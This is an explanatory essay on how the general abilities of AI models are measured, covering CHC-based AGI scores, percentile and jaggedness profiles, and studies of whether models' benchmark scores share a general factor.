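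### The Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory

The list comes from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. Its main evidence comes from people's test scores. Researchers give many different tests to many people, then use a statistical method called factor analysis to find groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. If people who remember long lists of digits also tend to remember long lists of words, the two tests probably draw on a common ability.

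The theory has three levels. The bottom level contains more than 80 narrow abilities, such as induction (working out a rule from examples). The middle level contains the broad abilities. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists 16 of these from the psychologist Kevin McGrew's work, which combined Carroll's model with Cattell and Horn's. They include fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems), comprehension-knowledge (roughly, what a person has learned), short-term memory, visual processing and smell. The top level is a single general factor. Nearly all the major intelligence tests that psychologists give one-on-one now follow the theory, at least implicitly.

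### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) turned this theory into a test for machines. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its co-authors include McGrew and AI researchers as different in outlook as Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus. The paper leaves out six physical or sensory abilities, such as smell and touch, and forms ten abilities from the rest. Each of the ten is worth 10 points.

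| Ability | Example of a test | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems in algebra and calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around fixed dates and flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
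| Long-term memory storage | Recall what someone said yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a pictured maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two rhythms match | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Do simple multiplication quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

The main gap was memory storage, where both models scored zero. Their parameters stayed fixed after training, so they could not retain anything from one session to the next. They could keep a long document or conversation available while they worked on it, but this takes a lot of computation and doesn't scale to weeks of accumulated experience.

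A third of GPT-5's 30-point gain came from seeing and hearing, which GPT-4 could not do at all. Weak perception also lowered GPT-5's scores in other categories. All six points it lost for working memory were on tests that involved images or sound. Some weaknesses therefore lower the total more than others, even though every ability is worth 10 points. A blind professor would lose most of the points for visual processing and several more elsewhere, though few people would call the professor narrow. Hendrycks and colleagues partly allow for this by saying that 100% represents someone who has mastered everything on the list, which is more than a college degree requires.

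The definition describes tasks rather than supplying a fixed set of questions, so anyone can grade a model with the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for a developer to train for the test, but two graders may reach different totals. Aguilera Briones praises the definition for naming its comparison group and drawing on a century of test construction, but points out that it leaves open whether doing a task only when prompted is enough. For example, a model might plan a trip well when asked but never notice on its own that a trip needed planning.

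These totals are out of date, since the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues gives scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 would very likely do better than GPT-5 on some parts of the list. For example, GPT-5 got none of the four points for avoiding invented facts, but Mollick (2026) writes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that Fable's unevenness is no longer about simple errors or hallucinations.

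In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) expected ordinary engineering to close most of GPT-5's gaps. On part of SPACE, a spatial reasoning benchmark, scores had risen from 43.8% for GPT-4o in May 2024 to 70.8% for GPT-5, against a human average of 88.9%. They thought memory storage would need a breakthrough, though one no larger than the first reasoning models. Adam Khoja, who also co-wrote the definition, gave a 50% chance that a publicly released model would score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a later note, he wrote that the latest models had made him more confident in this forecast.

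### What an average hides

Suppose a system gets full marks for nine of ten abilities and zero for the tenth, memory storage, for a total of 90%. A second system that scores nine out of ten on each ability also totals 90%, but it can remember what its user told it last week. Hendrycks and colleagues use the first case to warn that their own total score can mislead, and they recommend publishing the ten separate results with it.

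Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, would change the arithmetic instead. In an ordinary average, strength in mathematics can make up for a missing memory. A geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so a single zero brings the result down to zero. Both belong to a family of averages:

M(p) = (average of sᵖ over all abilities)^(1/p)

Here *s* is the score on one ability. M(p) is the ordinary average when *p* is 1, approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0, and is the harmonic mean when *p* is −1. Low scores pull the harmonic mean down even more than the geometric mean. Fourati's measure is the average of M(p) as *p* runs from −1 to 1. On this measure, GPT-4's score falls from 27% to 7%, and GPT-5's falls from 58% to 24%. The 58% is one percentage point higher than GPT-5's score under the current version of the definition.

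The exact figures mean little. A score of zero would make the mean zero over half of the range, so Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. Replacing them with one thousandth would give 31%, although a system with a thousandth of a human memory is hardly more useful than one with a millionth. Fourati also points out that 24% is close to GPT-5's scores of about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, but percentages on two unrelated scales can easily be close by chance.

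Fourati's argument for the measure is better than the measure itself. Fourati holds that abilities depend on each other, so the weakest limits what the whole system can do. This is true of a job that takes weeks and requires remembering the first day, but much less true of answering a single question. A person with severe amnesia can't hold most jobs but may still reason and converse well, so neither 90% nor zero describes that condition well.

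The choice of weights matters as much as the kind of average. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also starts from CHC theory, but gives half the total to sensing and movement and divides the other half among quantitative, fluid, visual and verbal reasoning. A system with no body but perfect reasoning of all four kinds would score 50%. It could score 100% under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, which leaves out movement because it is meant to measure the mind and not the quality of its "actuators or sensors".

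### DeepMind's profile of percentiles

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind do not calculate a total score. Their March 2026 framework draws more widely on psychology and neuroscience and lists ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions, such as planning and resisting an impulse. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several basic ones. Speed is not on the list because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, but the researchers want evaluators to measure it for every faculty.

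The first step is to test the system on a broad set of tasks, each targeting a particular ability. Developers should not see the questions beforehand, and an independent body should check both the tasks and the results. The tasks should vary in format, because a system may just be good or bad at multiple choice. Some should be easy for people, because machines sometimes fail these.

The second step is to give the same tasks to a large sample of people, with the same instructions and tools. The sample should be demographically representative of adults who have completed upper secondary school, the equivalent of an American high-school degree. This improves on the 2025 definition, which uses a well-educated adult as its standard but doesn't require testing a sample of such adults.

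In the last step, evaluators work out what percentage of the sample the system outperforms on each faculty. A system might outperform 95% of people at reasoning and 20% at social cognition. The result is a profile of ten percentiles. Each includes an estimate of its uncertainty, because a model can give very different answers when it repeats a complex task.

Burnell and colleagues say that a system that beats the median person on all ten faculties is likely to do well in many real situations. Most people would not meet that standard. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. If every pair had a correlation of 0.5 and the scores followed a bell curve, one person in eleven would be. A machine could therefore fall short of this standard and still be as evenly capable as most people in the sample.

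The paper profiles three hypothetical systems because many of the tests didn't exist yet. Burnell and colleagues announced a public competition on the data-science site Kaggle to create tests for the five faculties with the largest gaps: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. It ran from March 17 to April 16, with $200,000 in prizes and results due on June 1. *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026) describes one entrant's benchmark for the executive functions track. Entries like this supply tests for the first step, but someone still has to give them to the human sample to produce a profile.

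*Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) describes DeepMind's next public benchmark, a set of 544 prompts that test whether models answer simple, everyday questions correctly every time. The benchmark measures consistency, which a profile based on one attempt at each task would miss, but it is not organised around the ten faculties.

### Measuring jaggedness

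A percentile shows how many people a system beats but not by how much. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, use a scale that keeps some of that information. Meredith Ringel Morris also led the work on DeepMind's grid of AGI levels. For each task, they subtract the human average μ from the model's score *x* and divide by the human standard deviation σ, which measures how much people vary:

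z = (x − μ) / σ

A *z* of 1 means that the model is one standard deviation above the average person. A machine may be thousands of standard deviations ahead at arithmetic, and one such value would swamp everything else, so they limit *z* to a range such as −3 to 3. The set of *z* values for all the tasks is the model's jaggedness profile. The jaggedness index, J, is the standard deviation of those values:

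J = √(average of (z − z̄)²)

Here z̄ is the model's average *z*. The jaggedness trend is the change in J from one generation of a model to the next.

The worked example uses two tests and two of Google's models. On the 2025 AIME mathematics exam, the human average was 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5. On the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, the human average was 64.2% with a standard deviation of 22.8 points.

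| Model | AIME score | AIME *z* | ARC-AGI-1 score | ARC-AGI-1 *z* | Average *z* | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 | 1.99 | 41% | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 | 2.29 | 75% | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

The newer model did better on both tests but improved more on its weaker one, so J fell by about 0.6. Morris and colleagues offer this example only to illustrate the method, but it also shows that much of a model's apparent jaggedness can come from comparing it with different people on different tasks. The people who take the AIME are strong mathematics students, whom the paper treats as experts, while the ARC figure comes from a more ordinary group of adults. Compared with ordinary adults, both models would probably reach the limit of 3 in mathematics, and J would be 2.01 and 1.27.

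J measures unevenness, which isn't the opposite of generality. A system that is equally bad at everything has a J of 0, as Morris and colleagues acknowledge. If Deep Blue had a *z* of 3 for chess and −3 for nine other tasks, its J would be 1.8. A system with a *z* of 3 on five of those ten tasks and −3 on the other five would have the highest possible J, which is 3. It would be more jagged than Deep Blue and also far more general. Morris and colleagues suggest judging generality by a system's floor, the level below which its abilities don't fall, but both systems have a floor of −3. Their average *z* differs, at −2.4 for Deep Blue and 0 for the other system, and the difference in generality is also clear from their profiles.

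People are also better at some tasks than others. Because each *z* compares the model with a group's average, a model with the same pattern of strengths and weaknesses as that group counts as perfectly smooth. The index therefore measures how far a model's pattern differs from the human one.

The method works with any list of tasks. A list of mental abilities has a manageable ten to twenty headings, but it may miss skills that only machines have. Lists of practical skills are easier for users to interpret but much longer. One American database has 232 work activities, and a European one has about 14,000 skills. Evaluators could also use the tasks people use AI for, though the mix of tasks changes as the models change.

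### Whether human tests suit machines

All these methods assume that a test measures much the same thing in a machine as in a person. This assumption about construct validity often fails. For example, reversing a list of digits tests a person's memory, but a program a few lines long can do it without being able to do anything else.

The difference can also make a machine look worse than it is. Psychologists measure reasoning with Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test in which people complete visual patterns. Khoja and Hiscott report that leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher, enough to beat most people, when they received the same problems as text instead of pictures. The picture version had largely tested how well those models could interpret images.

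CHC theory could also omit an essential ability that a machine lacks. The theory is based on factor analysis, which identifies abilities from differences between people's scores. If nearly everyone had an ability to the same degree, it would produce almost no differences in scores, so factor analysis would be unlikely to identify it.

Burnell and colleagues have a reasonable reply to much of this. They expect some human faculties to be irrelevant to machines, and machines to have others that people lack. They use the list to choose what to test, which doesn't require a machine's abilities to be organised like a person's. Testing each faculty with several kinds of task should show when a machine fails because of the format, as happened with the matrices. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise recommend rewording questions to see whether a model still performs as well.

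This reply works better for low scores than for high ones. If a system fails at something most people can do, in every format anyone tries, it has a gap in its abilities, however those abilities are organised. A high score is useful only if it predicts success at other things, as it does in people. According to both DeepMind papers, researchers have yet to establish how a machine's scores on mental abilities relate to its performance at practical work.

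### Tools as part of the system

A system's score may depend on its tools. Burnell and colleagues would still test the whole system, including any search engine or code runner its developer has built in. Companies often don't disclose how the parts fit together, so testing the model alone may be impossible, and the result wouldn't describe the system people use. The researchers add that the human brain also has specialised parts.

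They compare crediting a machine for its tools to calling a person more intelligent for having a calculator. The problem is especially serious when a tool replaces the ability being tested. If a system can search the internet during a history quiz, the quiz no longer measures its memory for history. Burnell and colleagues require, at a minimum, that the people in the comparison have the same tools. That makes the contest fair, but a quiz that both sides take with a search engine still tests searching rather than memory for history.

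Hendrycks and colleagues are much more suspicious of such help. They use the term "capability contortions" for strengths or tools that cover for a missing ability, such as a search engine that makes up for unreliable recall. The two approaches could therefore disagree about the same system's memory. Burnell and colleagues care how well a system keeps track of information over time, by whatever means, so saving notes and consulting them the next day could count as remembering. Hendrycks and colleagues might see the notes as hiding the lack of a memory that learns from experience.

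Even they don't object to every addition. They suggest that a long-term memory could be an added module that keeps adjusting the model's parameters. They care whether the addition does everything a memory does, and saved notes usually do only part of that. Notes can record that a customer dislikes phone calls, but they are less likely to give a system the feel for a job that a person acquires over several months.

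The best practice is to test a system with and without the tool where possible, and publish both results. The AGI Society does this in effect when it lists GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores with and without the adapter. An employer can reasonably care only about the higher score, since employees also use tools such as calculators. Someone who wants to know how the system would handle a problem that no tool has been built for also needs the lower score.

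### Whether human intelligence consists of performing tasks

*Antiqua et nova*, a note on artificial and human intelligence that two Vatican offices published in January 2025, rejects the comparison at a more basic level. It observes that AI researchers define intelligence by function and call a machine intelligent if it produces the right results. In the note's account, human intelligence is a faculty of the whole person, who has a body, lives in relationships with others and seeks to understand what is true and good. Completing tasks is only one use of that faculty. On this view, a machine that had every ability on every list of human abilities would match the products of human intelligence without having the faculty itself. The note also warns that treating human and artificial intelligence as equivalent encourages people to value each other for the work they can do.

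Supporters of the lists can accept most of this. Burnell and colleagues state that their framework concerns what a system can accomplish, not how it does so. CHC theory likewise describes only how people's test scores vary. A psychologist who uses it need not believe that a mind is nothing more than a set of scores, or that a person with higher scores is worth more. The note and the frameworks conflict only if someone takes a full set of high scores as proof that a machine understands things as a person does.

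Part of the objection can be tested, however. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) cites a substantial body of cognitive science research according to which higher thought is rooted in perception and action. If having a body matters to thinking, systems without one should keep failing at certain tasks, perhaps those that depend on a sense of how objects behave when someone handles them. Better tests could find such failures, and if machines stopped failing, that would count against the claim. The note's claim about the nature of understanding doesn't predict that a machine will fail any particular test, so a profile of scores can neither support nor refute it.

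## Whether machine abilities rise together

Researchers can give the same tests to many systems and check whether those that do well on one test tend to do well on the others. If they do, a gain in mathematics is a reason to expect gains in programming and reading too, and a single number can summarise most of the differences between systems. Otherwise, a gain on one test gives little reason to expect gains on the others.

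Psychologists have asked whether people's abilities rise together since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that scores on very different mental tests correlate positively. Someone who is better than average at arithmetic is likely to be better than average at vocabulary, and the same is true of nearly every pair of tests psychologists have tried. They call this pattern the positive manifold. Spearman proposed that every test draws partly on one shared ability, general intelligence or *g*, and partly on something specific to that test.

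### From a table of correlations to a general factor

A correlation is a number between −1 and 1. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise exactly in step, while 0 means that a high score on one test gives no reason to expect a high score on the other.

Researchers use factor analysis to look for a few hidden quantities, or factors, that would produce the correlations between every pair of tests. If *g* were the only thing the tests had in common, the correlation between two tests would be the product of their loadings, where a test's loading is its correlation with *g*. Loadings of 0.9 for vocabulary, 0.8 for arithmetic and 0.7 for puzzles would give correlations of 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56. Researchers know the correlations and work backwards to the loadings. If no set of loadings on *g* alone fits, they add a second factor, and then perhaps a third.

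Principal component analysis is a related method. It looks for the weighted sum of the test scores that captures as much of the variation as possible. Suppose five tests all correlate with each other at 0.82, the average that Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found among eight AI benchmarks. Rescale each test so that its variance is 1, which makes the total variance 5. The tests are interchangeable, so the best weighted sum gives them equal weight, and its variance is:

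1 + 4 × 0.82 = 4.28

The first component accounts for 4.28 of the 5 units of variance in the five tests, or 86%. Of those 4.28 units, 1 is a test's own variance and the other 3.28 come from its correlations with the other four tests. If the tests were unrelated, each of the five components would account for 20%.

The percentage depends on the method and the number of tests as well as on the data. Factor analysis leaves out the variation unique to each test, so a single factor would account for 82% of the variance in this example instead of 86%. If every pair of tests correlates at 0.5, the first component accounts for 75% of the variance with two tests and 54% with twelve. Percentages from different studies are therefore only roughly comparable.

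Researchers also have to decide how many factors to keep, since even random scores produce some large factors by chance. In a common check called parallel analysis, they generate random data with the same number of test-takers and tests, then keep a factor only if it is larger than the random data would usually produce.

A general factor describes differences between test-takers, so it can be very strong even in a group that can hardly do anything. Five models that scored 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5% on every test would have a perfect general factor and would still fail nearly every question. A task that every model failed completely would not affect the factor, because the models' scores on it would not differ. A strong general factor among AI models therefore shows that a model's score on one test helps predict its scores on the others, but not that any of the models succeeds at a wide range of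 tasks.

### A summary or a cause

Psychologists have argued for more than a century about what *g* is. Krakauer distinguishes psychometric *g* from psychological *g*. Psychometric *g* is a statistical regularity, the first component of a set of test scores, and hardly anyone disputes it. Psychological *g* would be something in the mind that causes this regularity. Spearman thought of it as a kind of mental energy, and later researchers have proposed that it is the speed or efficiency of the brain.

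Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that the regularity does not require any such cause. He proposed that the mind has many small, independent elements and that each test draws on a large sample of them. Suppose there are 100 elements, each test uses 80 picked at random, and a person's score is the sum of the elements used. Two tests will share 64 elements on average, so their scores will correlate at about 64/80, or 0.8. Every pair of tests would correlate strongly, and a factor analysis would find a dominant general factor, although no element is general and none affects any other.

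Mutualism, a more recent account of the correlations, proposes that abilities that start out separate help each other develop. For example, a child who reads well picks up more words, and a larger vocabulary makes reading easier. After some years, children who are ahead in one ability tend to be ahead in the other, even though no single ability underlies both.

All three accounts have counterparts for AI models. One underlying ability might drive all of a model's scores. The tests might overlap, since nearly every benchmark requires a model to read a question, follow instructions and keep track of what it has written. Or training on one subject might help with another, as when practice with computer code improves step-by-step reasoning. Developers might also deliberately improve each new model at everything before they release it, a possibility with no close parallel in people.

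### What the studies of models have found

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, took 3,862 models from a public repository and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. They used 12 tests of knowledge, reading, mathematics and reasoning. Scores on all 66 pairs of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for a wide range of tests in people. The general factor accounted for 66% of the variance, compared with 40% to 50% in people.

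This does not mean that models have more general intelligence than people. Ilić and Gignac point out that many of the tests have hundreds of questions and that models don't get tired, so the scores contain less random error and correlate more strongly. The tests were also more alike than those in a full set of human intelligence tests, and none measured spatial ability. Ilić and Gignac called their factor "artificial general ability" because it might reflect what the models had learned more than their capacity to solve new problems.

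An earlier study had found three factors instead of one. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models from the GPT-3 period on 27 tasks. They interpreted the factors as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting ordinary text). Models trained to follow instructions tended to score higher on reasoning and lower on language modelling. This makes sense, because learning to answer questions moves a model away from imitating ordinary text. The result shows that changing a model can raise one ability while lowering another.

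The two results conflict less than they seem to. The three factors correlated with each other at 0.22 to 0.51, so a weaker general factor could lie behind them. The three-factor solution also fitted the data poorly, as one would expect with so few models. The number of factors depends partly on the rule for keeping them. Zhu (2026) illustrates this in *One Capability or Many?* with a later study of 60 models that found eight factors.

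Most of the larger and more recent analyses have found one dominant factor. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found one in the scores of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports one that explains almost 70% of the variance in another collection of results, and two smaller factors that were also larger than chance would produce. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, ran a component analysis of its own collection and found that the first component explained only about half of the variance. The figure may be lower because this collection was more varied and included tests of computer use, video and games.

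| Study | Models | Tests | Average correlation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 0.56 | Three factors with 82% of the variance together, and at most 33% each |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 0.73 | General factor with 66% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | – | General factor with 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 0.82 | First component with 90% |
| Zhu | 96, counting different settings of a model separately | 12 | 0.79 | First component with 79% |

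A separate comparison by Epoch AI suggests that the subject of a test has little effect on how models rank. Epoch sorted benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, then compared how each one ranked the models. The median correlation was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for two in different categories. However, some pairs of benchmarks had only five models in common, and models from very different years will come out in the same order on almost any test.

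### Bigger and newer models

That last problem affects all these studies. Suppose a company releases one model a year for five years, and each is better than the last at everything. Every test will rank the five models in the same order, and the correlations between tests will be close to 1. The general factor will then mostly reflect the release date.

Size has a similar effect. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, the general factor correlated at 0.54 with the number of parameters, with most of the gain coming below about 10 billion. Kearns (2025) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the dominant factor in such studies is largely a proxy for size, and proposes a statistical model that separates size from ability. According to Zhu, removing the effect of size from Kearns's data lowered the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48, which is still about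 as high as in people.

Companies rarely publish the size of their leading models, so studies of those models use the release date instead. They fit a trend over time for each benchmark and keep only how far each model scores above or below it. When Krakauer did this for 19 models, all the correlations remained positive and the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. Zhu fitted three factors, and the first factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. This drop was very uncertain because there were only 96 sets of scores, and the 95% interval ran from a rise of about 5 points to a fall of about 33.

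Adjusting for release date also removes some real improvement, because newer models have better data and training. Even so, among models released at about the same time, those that are better at one thing are usually better at others. The likely reasons include differences in size, data and budget.

*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of which changes to a model have broad effects. It analyses answers to individual questions from more than 4,000 open models on six benchmarks. A general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark described the answers best. Larger models reliably scored higher on the general factor. Training in following instructions was associated with a large gain on the factor for the instruction-following benchmark and a loss on the factor for MuSR, a benchmark of informal reasoning. Hardy and colleagues suggest a possible trade-off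 between the two. The gain was very consistent across their samples but the loss was not, so the evidence for a trade-off is weaker than the evidence that this training mainly improves instruction following.

Zhu tested how well a single overall score predicts results on a benchmark left out of that score. Four of the twelve benchmarks imitated paid professional work or jobs that require tools. Zhu left out each of the four in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A simple average of the eleven accounted for 77% of the variation, and three factors accounted for 81%. This small improvement was larger than chance with the methods that predicted best, but with another family of methods the average predicted better. Zhu also found no separate factor for the work benchmarks. For someone choosing a model for office work, an overall score is a good first guide, and the separate scores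 add a little.

### A possible fall since 2024

Krakauer argues that machine abilities have begun to diverge. The evidence is a comparison of models from successive periods on four benchmarks, covering general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics and programming.

| Release period | Models | First component |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
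| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer's explanation is that every laboratory first built larger models and trained them on more data, which improved every ability at once. The laboratories later specialised, for example in models that reason at length before answering, and their models began to differ in more varied ways.

The 64% figure comes from only four models and can't support this conclusion. Krakauer tested the earlier periods by shuffling the scores on each benchmark, which removes any real relationship between the benchmarks. With seven models, the first component of the shuffled scores reached 64% about one time in twenty, and with four models that would happen more often. A share of 64% among four models is therefore compatible with no general factor, but also with a strong one, since replacing a single model could change the result a lot. Krakauer acknowledges that four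 models are too few for the usual test and that the apparent second factor is only suggestive.

The fall from 92% to 80% is only slightly better supported, because it compares eight models with seven. It could also have occurred even if the models' abilities were as closely related as before. By 2024 the leading models were close to full marks on some of these benchmarks, so the remaining differences between them were small and depended more on luck and on errors in the questions, which lowers correlations. Zhu's data, from July 2026, include many more models and harder tests, and the first component still accounts for 79%. That is hard to reconcile with a general factor that has been collapsing since 2024, though it doesn't refute Krakauer, because the two studies cover different ranges of models.

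### The Epoch Capabilities Index

If one dimension captures most of the differences between models, it makes sense to put them all on one scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index does this with scores from 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI. Few models have been tested on all of them, and old benchmarks stop distinguishing the best models once those models get nearly everything right. To handle this, the index compares the difficulty of two benchmarks using models that were tested on both. A chain of such comparisons can put models on the same scale even if they never took the same test.

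*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* gives the formula:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If α is 1, a model scores 73% when it is one unit above the difficulty, 88% when it is two units above, and 27% when it is one unit below. A program searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the known scores at once.

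The index's units are arbitrary. GPT-5's score went from 2.7 to 150 only because Epoch AI changed the scale, which is as harmless as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* raises the more serious objection that the spacing between models comes from the assumed curve. The curve treats a rise from 27% to 50% as equal to a rise from 50% to 73% on the same benchmark, but nothing in the data shows that these are equal gains in ability. Another curve might fit about as well and space the models differently. The index is therefore much better evidence of which model is more capable than of how much more capable it is, or of whether progress is speeding up.

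The index also doesn't show how broad a gain is. C is a compromise between all of a model's scores, so it would rise even if the model improved greatly at programming and at nothing else. Comparing the model's actual scores with those the formula predicts would show that the gain was narrow.

### Deep and contingent explanations

Epoch AI describes two situations that could produce a dominant general factor. In the "deep" one, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only raise that one ability, which improves the model at everything. In the "contingent" one, models have many separate abilities, and improving one doesn't improve the others. Developers pay to improve all of these abilities because customers want models that can do many things.

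If the deep explanation is right, a record score in mathematics is a sign that the model will also be better at law and medicine, whereas under the contingent explanation the model will be better at those only if the developer also worked on them.

Correlations between skills can't show whether models differ in one general ability or whether some laboratories spent more on every skill. Suppose five laboratories have budgets of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 units, and each divides its budget evenly among five unrelated skills. One unit of spending on a skill buys one point. The poorest laboratory's model gets 0.2 points in every skill, the next gets 0.4, and so on up to 1.0. Every correlation is exactly 1, and the first principal component accounts for all the variance. A factor analysis would therefore produce a perfect general factor, even though spending on one skill never improves another. If the laboratories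 had spent the same budgets on one general ability, the correlations would be the same.

The contingent explanation makes a different prediction once laboratories stop dividing their budgets in the same way. Suppose the richest laboratory moves 0.2 units from each of the other four skills into programming. Its model then scores 1.8 points in programming and 0.8 in each of the others. The correlation between programming and each other skill falls to 0.79. The first component still accounts for about 94% of the variance, and a second now accounts for the other 6%. The second component contrasts programming with the other four skills, and the specialised laboratory's model scores highest on it.

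Epoch AI's data contain a similar second component. Its weights are positive for benchmarks in which a model works as an agent, such as operating a computer or doing office jobs in a simulated company, and negative for understanding video, a picture test of simple physics, and the hardest level of FrontierMath. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. A colleague of the analyst recognised the pattern as Claude's, and Epoch AI called the component "Claudiness".

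Epoch AI treats this as a small piece of evidence for the contingent explanation. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a side effect. If the pattern is real, it rules out the purest form of the deep explanation, in which models differ only in how much of one ability they have.

The evidence is weak, as Epoch AI says, because the second component was only just larger than random data would produce. Many scores were also missing, and the analyst estimated them from models with similar scores, which may have strengthened existing patterns. Claude did not stay behind in mathematics, since it helped Levent Alpöge to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. But this doesn't settle whether abilities rise together, because the improvement could have come from a general advance or from deliberate work on mathematics.

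Developers' spending may be a better clue to whether abilities rise together. Epoch AI notes that developers are investing heavily in specialised training data, including practice environments for particular industries. They would have less reason to do this if training on any one task improved all the others. But they might still buy such data because training a model in many industries also improves it in others.

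Both explanations are probably partly true. Early language models became better at translation, summaries and answering questions through training on ordinary text alone, which is hard to explain if the link between abilities is purely contingent. Instruction training, though, seems to help mainly with following instructions. Finding out how much a gain in one area carries over to others takes experiments that train a model on one thing and measure the effect on another. Until those are done, a high correlation between mathematics and law justifies predicting that a model with a high mathematics score will do well in law, but not that more mathematics training would make it better at law.

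### When people are on the same scale

All these general factors come from comparing models with each other. The pattern changes when people are included, because they find different things hard. On GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option, graduate-level science questions, highly skilled people from other fields scored 22%, slightly worse than guessing. Experts in the relevant field scored 81%, and the best model scored 95%. On the picture test of simple physics, three volunteers got almost everything right, while many models did badly.

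No single index can represent both the model's win on the science questions and the person's win on the physics pictures. In the formula for the Epoch Capabilities Index, a higher C gives a higher score on every benchmark, so whichever of the two has the higher C should win on both.

In September 2026, researchers published an extension of the index that replaces C with four separate abilities. Each benchmark has a weight for each ability, so a strong ability can make up for a weak one. The formula also allows for lucky guesses. The test-takers included nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts. The researchers used a program to derive the four abilities from the scores, then named each ability after the benchmarks that depended on it most.

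| Ability | Typical tests | Best models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Abstract and visual puzzles | Probably above average adults, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Graduate science, research mathematics | Above every group |
| Agentic capabilities | Long software and freelance jobs | About level with skilled generalists |
| Older question answering | Reading and common-sense questions | Below people, but nobody had tested recent models |

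Whether people or machines rank higher therefore depends on the ability. This version predicted held-out scores much better than a single index did, which is good evidence that one dimension is not enough to describe people and models together, even though one describes models alone fairly well. The lead in science calls for caution, because those benchmarks test knowledge across a field more than the ability to do research. The human lead on the older questions may reflect the age of the models, most of which had scored around 90% by mid-2024.

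The four abilities are much less certain than they look in the table. Only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark had a score, and a typical test-taker had about six. With so little data, many different sets of abilities fit equally well. Before repeated runs of the program agreed on the same four, the researchers had to assume that experts are at least as good as skilled generalists at everything and that each new model in a series probably improves on the last. Even then, four of the ten runs settled on a different solution, which differed mainly in where it placed people on agentic work. In those runs, the best models were also still below the average adult in fluid intelligence.

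Even when people and models get similar scores, they may find different parts of a task hard. Haznitrama and colleagues gave 11 people and 10 models a search game in which players open boxes to find hidden tokens and should avoid boxes that can no longer contain one. People averaged 0.90 out of 1 from memory and 0.98 with a record of their earlier moves, so remembering was their main difficulty. The models always had the record, yet several scored close to zero on the harder version with pictures. In one condition, GPT-5 scored 0.63 with pictures alone and 0.99 with pictures and a text description.

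Haznitrama and colleagues also checked whether the versions of their three tests that were hardest for people were also hardest for each model. Only GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro matched people's pattern of difficulty about as closely as people matched one another's. The other eight models showed no such match, and some did relatively better on versions where people struggled. A general factor in the models' scores can't show this difference from people, because it describes only how the models differ from one another.

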